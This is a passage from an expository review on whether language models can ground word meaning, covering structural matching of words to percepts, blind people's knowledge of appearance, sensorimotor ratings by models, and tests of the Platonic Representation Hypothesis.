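Entailments and equalities connect expressions to one another, so the octopus couldn't use them alone to work out which object is a coconut. They could help if the octopus had a separate set of percepts to compare them with. Suppose a learner has worked out from text how similar three colour words are, and has measured with a camera how similar three colours look, but has no examples of a word paired with a colour.

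| Words | Distance in text | Colours | Distance for the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and "orange" | 2 | A and B | 8 |
| "red" and "blue" | 7 | A and C | 7 |
| "orange" and "blue" | 8 | B and C | 2 |

"Orange" is at distances 2 and 8 from the other words, and only colour B is at those distances from the other colours, so "orange" must be B. By the same reasoning, "red" must be C and "blue" must be A. Only one matching works because the three distances are all different. If they were all equal, all six possible matchings would fit.

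Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle can be paired with twelve words in 479,001,600 ways, but only 24 of these preserve the distances. Those 24 come from turning the circle to any of twelve positions, with or without flipping it over. Telling the learner which hue is red leaves two matchings, one running clockwise from red and the other anticlockwise. A second known pair shows which is correct, unless its hue is directly opposite red, because both matchings give that hue the same word.

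A learner that knows only how words relate to each other and how percepts relate to each other therefore needs those relations to be uneven in order to match words to percepts. If the relations are symmetrical, a few known word–percept pairs can resolve the ambiguity. The relations among colours are fairly uneven. For example, yellow is most vivid when it is light, and blue when it is dark.

Real distances are also imprecise. If errors in the text swapped the 7 and the 8 in the table, the learner would confuse "red" with "orange" but still get "blue" right. The learner may also have to choose among more candidates, since a camera records many shades of red and some colours that have no common name. Three words and five candidate colours allow 60 possible matchings instead of 6. Quine's puzzle about "gavagai" would remain, because rabbits and undetached rabbit parts could fit the same place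 in the structure.

### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic problem for anyone who relies on structure. Bertrand Russell had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if any list of pairs counts as a relation, then any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like.

We can declare that the "distance" is 2 between a mug and a key, 7 between the mug and a stapler, and 8 between the key and the stapler. The three objects then have exactly the same structure as "red", "orange" and "blue". We learn nothing about the objects from this match except that there are three of them.

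The usual reply is that only natural relations count, such as how similar things look, and not relations invented to produce a match. Søgaard makes a version of this reply for language models. The distance between two word vectors is measured by cosine, which nobody chooses afterwards to suit the result. He also requires the relations in a world model to be recognisable.

This answer is incomplete. The mug example kept the distances between words but invented the distances between objects, so something must also fix the relations between objects. A vision system that treats red as closer to orange than to blue before anyone compares it with text would do this, as would a person's colour vision.

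Søgaard also borrows a condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A match counts if the system is sensitive to the relations among its representations, if the corresponding relations in the world matter to it, and if the match directly helps explain why the system succeeds. The invented distances on the desk fail this test because they don't help anything succeed. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that the condition still lets in too many matches, since scientists could mention many different correlations when they explain a success. But the condition does exclude Newman's arbitrary matches. For colours, the obvious relations to use are the ones that perceivers rely on to tell colours apart, but a text-only model has no colour perception.

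### Learning reference from raw text

According to Xie and Alanwar, Søgaard argues that reference is probably learnable from raw text because the patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages and senses. The reasoning is that people tend to use words together when they encounter the corresponding things together, so words in text should have roughly the same arrangement as things in experience. If two arrangements are similar enough, they can be aligned with few or no examples, so a learner could connect words to percepts without anyone pairing them.

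Søgaard imagines a radio tuned to a talk station and fitted with a language model and a one-pixel camera. The radio learns from conversation that "violet" and "purple" occur in similar contexts and that "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in less similar ones. Its camera separately records how colours differ. Unless the colours are all equally spaced, the radio can match the two arrangements to learn which word goes with which colour, even if nobody names a colour while the camera is pointing at it. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) describes the practical version, in which an AI system matches a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects.

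Researchers can measure how similar the two arrangements are. If they are similar enough, Bender and Koller are wrong about the unpaired photographs. The two collections together could connect "dog" to dogs, even though no single sentence or photograph would. Bender and Koller conceded that a related result, highly accurate translation learned without translated examples, would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they said that accurate translation may not require understanding, which seems reasonable if translation connects words only to other words.

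But Søgaard's argument assumes that the learner has a second representation to match with the words, one with a similar structure and not too much symmetry. The photographs and the radio's camera provide one. Text provides only the relations among words, so the percepts have to come from somewhere else. If the octopus crawled ashore and looked around for long enough, it might work out which things were coconuts without being told, but it couldn't do so from the telegrams alone.

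Søgaard points out that even in the sea, the octopus could notice which words arrive during storms or in winter. Each word it identified this way would be a known word–percept pair that made the rest easier to match. A model that trains on stored text doesn't get these clues, because it doesn't experience the weather in which people wrote.

It also matters who does the matching. Researchers can calculate a mapping between a text-only model and a vision model, but *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) proposes treating a mapping that the testers supply as part of their measuring instrument, not part of the system under test. The text-only model therefore doesn't gain any word–percept links from it. The radio has such links because it has its own camera and works out the matching itself.

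## Perceptual knowledge learned from language alone: blind people and text-only models

People born blind are in a similar position to the octopus, because they hear others call things red but never see anything red. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make up for this. In his example, a blind person learns to say that marigolds are yellow, but believes that yellow is how marigolds feel. A blind four-year-old called Kelli would not have made this mistake, because she already knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect them (Kim, Elli and Bedny, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, 2019).

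### What blind people know about animals

Kim and colleagues studied what blind adults know about how animals look. They tested 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online, and their answers provided a standard for comparison. Participants received only the animals' names, in Braille or in print.

In one task, blind and sighted people sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, and then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile. They then calculated the correlation between the two groups' counts across all the pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that blind and sighted people ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Sighted people also described their piles, and the score for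 ease of description was higher when they used few words and chose the same ones.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind and sighted groups agreed least about colour, which sighted people could usually describe in a word or two. This suggests that blind people don't learn mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", because they would then know most about whatever is easiest to describe.

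Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers. The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. When choosing between skin, scales, feathers and fur, 90% of them gave pigeons feathers, but half gave hippos fur, which most land mammals have. For sharks, 55% chose scales, which most fish have, while 75% of sighted people chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are hard to see. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot, while most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. An animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

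The argument against learning from descriptions is weaker if people often don't mention things that are easy to describe. Reporting bias makes this likely for typical colours. In a published reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. Kim and colleagues said they knew of no evidence that people talk about these colours less than about shapes. They also couldn't rule out Locke's own explanation, that a blind person can connect "round" to things they have touched but has nothing similar for "white". The mistakes about hippos are better evidence of inference, because few people would describe a hippo as furry.

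Inferring from an animal's kind is less useful for telling similar animals apart. When participants arranged 13 animals by size, the average orders for blind and sighted people were nearly identical, and 15 of the 20 blind participants correctly ranked elephants as larger than rhinos. But only sighted people consistently ranked bears as larger than cows. On average, individual blind participants agreed with the online group's order 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants.

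### Colours without sight

Blind people do better on how colours relate to one another. Blind adults know, for example, that red is similar to orange and different from blue. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies to support the view that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of which colours are similar. One of these studies, by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992), compared blind, colour-blind and normally sighted people.

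Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age think red is heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though the association is weaker in blind people. So people can acquire it without seeing colours, although seeing them seems to strengthen it.

However, people who know an object's colour don't always use it to compare objects. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which blind and sighted people judged how similar everyday objects were, and the two groups' judgements correlated at above 0.88. The blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to take colour into account, even if they had correctly said that bananas are yellow.

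Hauptman and colleagues tested whether blind people can infer how many colours an object has from its purpose. Nineteen adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults estimated the number of colours on 60 man-made objects. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups expected more colours on objects whose function benefits from them. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are usually for children and that colours get a child's attention.

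This shows that a blind person can make a good guess about an object's colours without having heard about them. But the guess also depends on knowing about children, attention and why people make books, which blind people learn partly from living among others.

Unlike text-only models, blind people can also learn through touch and other senses, so studying them doesn't isolate what language can teach. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* considers whether touch makes up for missing visual information in their concepts. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports an experiment in which people expressed words through silent gestures. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but about as often for objects that people do handle. For example, people in both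 groups might mime peeling a banana.

### Asking models about the senses

In the largest comparison of models with people, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 English words and compared the results with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people. Seven of the scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or action, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. Six more covered how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and another five covered actions with different parts of the body. The models initially replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

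GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives these correlations with people's ratings:

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven general scales, median | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Eleven sensory and motor scales, median | 0.35 | 0.57 |
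| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Actions with the feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with each other, so the 2025 study compared how well each model agreed with a person to how well two people agreed. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, the study found no good evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person did. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions.

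GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues think this suggests that images helped, but they acknowledge that they couldn't isolate their effect because the companies haven't published enough about how the models differ. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model may not need images to do this well.

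There is also some doubt about which models count as text-only. Hauptman and colleagues gave their colour-counting task to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its estimates correlated on average at 0.5 with those of blind and sighted participants alike. For the difference in colours within each pair of objects, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.60 with those of blind people but weren't significantly related to those of sighted people. This would be good evidence that the model and blind people learn similar things from language only if the model had never trained on images. Xu and colleagues say the available information indicates that GPT-4 did.

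Training on images doesn't guarantee good ratings either. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which can take images as input. Its ratings for sight were almost unrelated to people's (a correlation of −0.08). The researchers then trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on other words. Its correlation with people's ratings was now above 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and motor scales. Before this training, for example, it gave "shouter" fairly similar scores for every sense and action. Afterwards, it gave the word high scores for hearing and for actions with the mouth.

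The extra training contained ratings but no new pictures or sounds. To do well on words outside the training set, the model must have relied partly on what it had learned earlier, so its original scores underestimated that learning. Training on ratings of Dutch words also improved its ratings of English ones. But training on similar information presented as questions and answers helped very little, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to the rating task.

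Models may also have read the published ratings. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses fixed word vectors to predict people's ratings, in an attempt to avoid both this problem and that of hidden image training. This is a better way to measure what text contains, but it leaves out whatever a language model can infer by combining words.

### Abstract words

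So far, the questions have specified what the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) looked at what models mention without that guidance. They gave 21 models the instructions from two earlier psychology experiments, in which people saw an abstract word and listed whatever came to mind. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity.

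In the first experiment, the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the properties into four categories: sensing and acting, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words. If two of a word's four properties were about emotions, that category's share for the word was 50%. For each category, the researchers correlated each model's shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations.

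No model scored above about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would score about 0.97. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and different categories, the best models scored about 0.33 and people about 0.91. In the first experiment, the models gave too many word associations and too few emotions and internal states. They were also more like one another than like people, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people. When human coders checked the sorting for three leading models, the average score changed by only about 0.01.

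The same models did much better when asked directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly each word related to colour, emotion or morality. The best score was about 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these dimensions. Strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of the corresponding kind.

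The leading models in this study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, can all process images, so being limited to text can't fully explain the gap. The models resemble the blind participants who knew that bananas are yellow but made little use of the fact. The gap may also arise because companies train models to be helpful, and a model asked for properties may write something like a dictionary entry. An experiment that varied the instructions could test this. Until then, the result is strong evidence that models and people answer such requests differently, but weaker evidence that abstract words mean something different to models.

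### Rating, comparing and recognising

Models have often looked more humanlike in studies of similarity. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between text-only models' vectors for colour words partly matched the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models judge the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other sensations from written descriptions. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six areas tested. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, had no clear particular advantage with colour.

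These results need not conflict with the poor ratings that Xu and colleagues found, because a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose people rate how strongly they experience three things through smell, and give coffee 4, soap 3 and brick 1. A model gives them 1, 2 and 4. The model's order is the reverse of people's, so the correlation between their ratings is −1. But the differences between the words are the same for both: 1 between coffee and soap, 2 between soap and brick, and 3 between coffee and brick. The model would therefore get a perfect score on a test that compares only these differences.

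A model could also rate "red" and "green" perfectly for sight without knowing how different they look, because both words should get high ratings. Similarity judgements may draw on what people have written about perception. For example, a model trained on some music theory could judge two notes an octave apart to be similar without having heard either.

Recognising an instance, such as picking out the coffee by its smell or the red cup by its colour, is a separate ability. A blind person who knows that red is close to orange still can't find the red cup by looking, and a model could do well on both of the other tests without being able to recognise instances. Knowing which colours are similar may not even determine which word goes with which colour, given the symmetry of the hue circle.

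In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott points out that researchers have to put every question for a text-only model into words, so they can test only knowledge that words can express. If they can write down both the questions and the right answers, a model could in principle have learned those answers from text. A high score therefore can't show that a text-only model has everything a perceiver has. Low scores are also hard to interpret, as the extra training of GPT-4o-mini showed.

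Researchers can test recognition by adding a vision system to a model after it has learned from text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on text alone. They then connected each one to an existing vision network and trained the combination on about a million captioned images and several million instructions, many with pictures. All the models had therefore been trained on images before being tested, but they differed in the text they had been trained on beforehand.

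Models trained on more text generally answered questions about pictures better. The researchers also trained 16 models on equal amounts of text from different sources. For tasks such as counting objects and judging their positions, the best sources were rich in either reasoning, such as computer code and mathematics, or visual description, such as writing about food and the arts. A little visual description helped a lot, but adding more soon stopped helping. Perception depended more on the vision network and the training with pictures. So models seem to learn a good deal from text about how to use visual information, but they still need the vision network to provide it.

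Adding vision doesn't necessarily change how a model handles words, though. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested this in *A failure of Imagination* with code that draws rectangles and trapeziums. The code lists the coordinates of every line in a random order, so it is hard to tell which lines belong to the same shape, but the shapes are easy to count in the picture. The researchers compared two text models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo, with versions of them that were trained further with images.

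The image-trained versions did well when they saw the picture, but about as badly as the text models when they received only the code. Probes found some information about the shapes in the internal states of both kinds of model, but generally no more in the image-trained ones. Singh and colleagues then trained an image-trained model to produce, from the code alone, the internal states it would have had if it had also seen the picture. Its counting improved, even though this training included no questions or answers about the number of shapes.

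The experiment covers one artificial task and models that learned from text before they saw any images, so a model trained on both from the start might do better. Still, training on pictures may not be enough to give a model the word–percept links that some people think fix meaning. These models could recognise a trapezium when they saw one, but this didn't help them when they had only a description of its sides.

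## Whether vision models and language models share a structure

A text-only model can't recognise a dog in a photograph, but its internal states for "dog", "wolf" and "van" might still be arranged in the same way as a vision model's states for pictures of dogs, wolves and vans. Søgaard's radio relied on such a match to learn which word goes with which colour. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues make a bolder claim, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, pictures and captions are like those shadows, and large enough networks should arrive at the same representation from either.

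Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each event z has exactly one picture x and exactly one caption y. Some networks learn by judging whether two inputs occurred close together in time. Under ideal conditions, the similarity such a network gives to two inputs comes to match their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. If two events often happen together, their pictures and their captions occur together equally often, so:

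PMI(x₁, x₂) = PMI(z₁, z₂) = PMI(y₁, y₂)

A network trained on the pictures and one trained on the captions would therefore learn the same similarities. Real data don't meet the one-to-one assumption, because people can describe one scene in many ways. Huh and colleagues also accept that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". But colours behave roughly as the proof predicts. The layout of colour words learned from text partly matches human colour perception, and it also resembles a layout based on which colours occur together in photographs.

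### Counting shared neighbours

The numbers inside a vision model and a language model have no common scale, so Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take n captioned pictures and find, for each picture, the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions with the language model. If Vᵢ contains the neighbours of picture i and Lᵢ contains the neighbours of its caption, the score is the average over all pairs of:

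|Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k

Suppose there are five pictures with the captions "a dog", "a wolf", "a cat", "a bus" and "a van", and that the wolf and the bus happen to be standing in snow. With k = 2, the neighbours might be:

| Pair | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, bus | dog, cat | 0.5 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
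| Bus | van, wolf | van, dog | 0.5 |
| Van | bus, dog | bus, dog | 1 |

The score is 0.8. The captions don't mention the snow, which accounts for both mismatches. Two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, because each picture has only four possible neighbours and k is 2.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. Models that predicted text better tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

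### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with far more pictures to choose neighbours from. The score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million.

The test becomes stricter as the collection grows. Ten neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024, but only one in 1.5 million of a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other cars near it, and both models will find them because nothing else is close. In a huge collection, the vision model may find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Both sets are sensible, but they don't overlap. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the score stayed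 stable as the collection grew.

Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared with each other on the larger collections, so models of the same kind share fine distinctions that a vision model and a language model do not. This is better evidence that the two kinds differ than the drop alone, because a stricter test would lower any score.

Scores also fell when Koepke and colleagues gave each picture up to 11 captions. A caption's nearest neighbours are then often other captions of the same picture, while the picture's neighbours have to be different pictures. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measure, which can't distinguish real disagreement from a difference in the number of captions and pictures.

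They also tested whether better language models still matched vision more closely, using 55 models. Among recent models, the trend levelled off when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued when it was measured by text prediction. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of the levelling off to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with vision was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability was not significantly related to agreement, perhaps because arithmetic has less to do with how things look.

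With better captions, the neighbour score rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The Wikipedia captions therefore made the match look weaker than it is. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their reply doesn't affect the finding about fine distinctions.

### What survives a better baseline

Some measures of similarity give high scores even to unrelated models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes, both of which favour large models. First, measures of overall geometry tend to rise when internal states contain more numbers. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 possible pairs of layers, so the best match may score highly by chance.

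Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer go with their pictures, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After 200 shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is:

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

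After the correction, the correlation between language ability and agreement with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on centred kernel alignment, a common measure of overall geometry. It stayed near 0.85 on shared neighbours. More capable language models matched vision models better on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models scored 0.86 against each other on centred kernel alignment, while trained ones scored only 0.61, which is another reason to distrust uncorrected geometry scores.

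Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. "Local" is misleading, because their neighbourhoods were again ten items out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues point out that this is the coarse level at which agreement persists anyway.

### Turning "elephant" into a picture

If two arrangements have the same shape, rotating one should make it fit the other. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested whether this works for vision and language models. They averaged a vision model's states over many pictures of each concept and found the rotation that best fitted these averages to a language model's states for the corresponding words. They then applied the rotation to concepts they had left out of the fitting.

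With the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates for 64% of concepts, compared with 0.15% by chance. It was among the nearest ten for about a third of concepts and was the very nearest for about one in 20. The last figure slightly understates the accuracy, since "automobile" would count as a mistake for "car". But a group of 100 neighbours corresponded only to a broad class of things, so the rotation usually found only the right general region.

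Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether a rotation could also change what a model does. For each word, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the model's internal state most increases its tendency to produce that word:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output, and J describes how a change in the internal state affects the final state, averaged over many texts. They calculated these directions for Llama 3.1, a text-only model, and for Qwen3-VL, which also accepts images. They then fitted a rotation R between the two sets of directions, using 1,446 words that were not in the test set.

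Researchers subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal representation of a dog photograph. When asked what was in the picture, Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant".

The effect depended on where in the image the direction was added. Given two dog photographs side by side, with the change applied to only one, Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half in 92% of tests. Without the change it almost never did, and a rotation fitted to scrambled word pairs never worked. When questions asked about the object's visual attributes without naming it, the answers matched the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% before the change. On a plain grey image, the same method produced the new object's name only 26% of the time, so it did more than force the model to say a word.

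This is impressive evidence that the two models organise words in similar ways, but weaker evidence that text and vision lead to the same structure independently. Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, and Murphy and Brostow defined its visual directions by their effect on the words it produced. They also fitted the rotation using words they had already matched between the two models. The method worked fairly well even with simpler vectors based on how often words occur together, succeeding on 51% of whole pictures, compared with 87% for the directions from language models.

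### Image classifiers that never saw a word

Murphy and Brostow avoided the problem of paired text by testing 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories without ever receiving text. The researchers fitted a rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others.

Adding a language model's rotated direction for a category multiplied the classifier's odds of choosing that category, relative to the others, by about 20. Conversely, adding a classifier's direction made a language model more likely to produce the category's name. All 437 combinations of models showed an effect both ways.

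However, a language model's direction had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, measured on a logarithmic scale. About two thirds of the increase was shared with closely related categories. After the researchers subtracted this shared part, the intended category ranked above all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

The classifiers received only numbers as labels, but people had used nouns to decide which photographs got the same number. Naming therefore shaped the classifiers' categories, as it did for the vision network in the words-as-classifiers model, and this may partly explain the match. Murphy and Brostow found no such match in vision models trained without labels. Their result fits this explanation, but it also fits their own, which is that the method needs a model that outputs words or categories.

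Other measures show a match even for vision models trained without labels. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled pictures, and its neighbours overlap with those of language models. In the study by Li and colleagues, classifiers trained on labels gave the best results, but models that had only learned to fill in missing parts of pictures still did far better than chance. Labels probably account for only part of the match.

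### Matching without known pairs

Each of these rotations relied on known pairs of words and pictures or categories, which a learner with unpaired text and photographs wouldn't have. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, networks trained separately with LeCun's joint-embedding method must learn the same representation up to a rotation. The method trains a network to give similar representations to two inputs that belong together.

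Suppose an image network learns from pairs of photographs of related scenes, and a text network learns from pairs of descriptions of related scenes. If the same scenes are paired in both datasets, the two networks are solving the same mathematical problem, so the representations they learn can differ only by a rotation. The proof assumes that every photograph or description contains enough information to identify its scene, but real captions don't contain that much.

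Language models instead learn from the beginning of a document and its continuation. The two parts share a style and word choice as well as a subject, so the model also has to represent things that no picture contains. This may be why language models need so much text to match vision models. On the Wikipedia test, a small text network trained on pairs of descriptions scored 0.184, while a language model about 660 times larger scored 0.154.

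The theorem doesn't specify which rotation is correct, and the averages and overall spread of the two sets can't determine it. A learner therefore needs either known pairs or irregularities in the finer structure, as with the hue circle. In a test with 100 categories and no known pairs, the right category was among the top five guesses 64% of the time for the small text network and at most 56% of the time for ordinary language models, compared with 5% for random guessing.

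This is evidence against Bender and Koller's view that unpaired text and photographs contain nothing to connect "dog" with dogs. The result for ordinary language models is more relevant, because the small network was trained with information about which descriptions belonged together, which raw text doesn't provide. But 100 categories are far fewer than a full vocabulary, and Koepke and colleagues argue that matching without pairs has not scaled to realistic data.

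### Whether vision converges towards language

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, propose that other kinds of model are converging on the structure of language in particular. They take one captioned picture, find its ten nearest neighbours in one model, then find the ten nearest neighbours of each of those in the other model. They count a success if this second set of neighbours includes the original item. The success rate was 57.7% when they started with the language model and 56.6% when they started with the vision model.

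The gap that Zhang and colleagues found is a small difference in how the two kinds of model arrange things. They interpret it as movement towards language, but they didn't track models during training, so the result gives no evidence that either kind is moving. If larger models were getting closer to language, the gap should change with size, but it showed no such trend across models from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters. In artificial data, they could also produce a gap just by making one set of points more tightly clustered than the other.

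### Coarse and fine structure

Koepke and colleagues also compared models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, using detailed captions generated by Google's Gemini. They correlated the distances between pictures in a vision model with the distances between captions in a language model. The table gives the results as a share of the agreement between two vision models.

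| Distances compared | Vision–language agreement as a share of vision–vision agreement |
|---|---|
| Between the averages of different categories | about 84% |
| Between pictures in the same category | 77–85% |
| Between all pictures | 51–58% |

The paper concludes that the two kinds of model share coarse structure but organise fine structure differently. The figures don't fit that conclusion neatly, because agreement within categories is about as good as agreement between category averages. Nearly all the pairs in the last row come from different categories, so the models seem to differ most over how particular pictures of different things compare, such as whether a wolf in snow is more like a bus in snow or a cat on a sofa. Missing detail in the captions can't be the whole reason, since agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

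Even a perfect match wouldn't show what the models' states represent. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a similarity score can't determine whether a state represents dogs or the pattern of light that dogs reflect. In their view, that depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state.

Words can be connected to percepts even if language and vision models agree only in part, because one word covers many different states. A learner can apply "dog" correctly without arranging dogs by pose as a vision model does. But it does have to tell dogs from wolves, and the match between models is often too coarse for that. Li and colleagues' rotation seldom found the exact word, and much of the effect on the image classifiers spread to related categories. A text-only model given a camera but no named examples could probably label animals and vehicles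 correctly, but it might well call a wolf a dog.

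## Whether language models track states of the world

Knowing that dogs resemble wolves is different from knowing where a particular dog is. The woman at the window kept track of a dog even after it went behind the shed, and a language model has a similar task when it reads a story.

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) compared models with people on this task. In one of their stories, Mia puts a pen in a box, moves a coin from a drawer to a basket, finds a wallet in the basket and puts the wallet in the box. The reader has to say where the coin is. Among the 41 people whose answers the researchers analysed, accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for stories with three objects. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two language models from 2024, got nearly every answer right however complicated the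 story was. Replacing the objects with invented words such as "gallel" changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points, so they weren't just guessing from what people usually keep in drawers.

This doesn't show that either model had an up-to-date picture of Mia's room. In the paper's example stories, the answer is always the object's last location in the text. A model could answer correctly by looking up the coin's last move once the question arrived, without keeping a record of where anything was before then. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell these possibilities apart.

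### What would count as a world model

The robot vacuum cleaner met the basic definition from Li and colleagues, since a simple function could compute its position from the network's internal state. They add further conditions because some networks would meet this definition too easily.

| Term | What it requires | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the state off the raw input | A network that receives a pendulum's successive positions and "knows" its speed, which anyone could get by subtraction |
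| Emergent | No equally simple function can read the state off the output | A network whose task is to label reviews as positive or negative, and which must therefore represent that label somewhere |
| Causal | Some aspect of the output depends on the internal model | Information that is present in the network but plays no part in what it does |
| Causally complete | The internal model determines the whole output | A network that also relies on other information |

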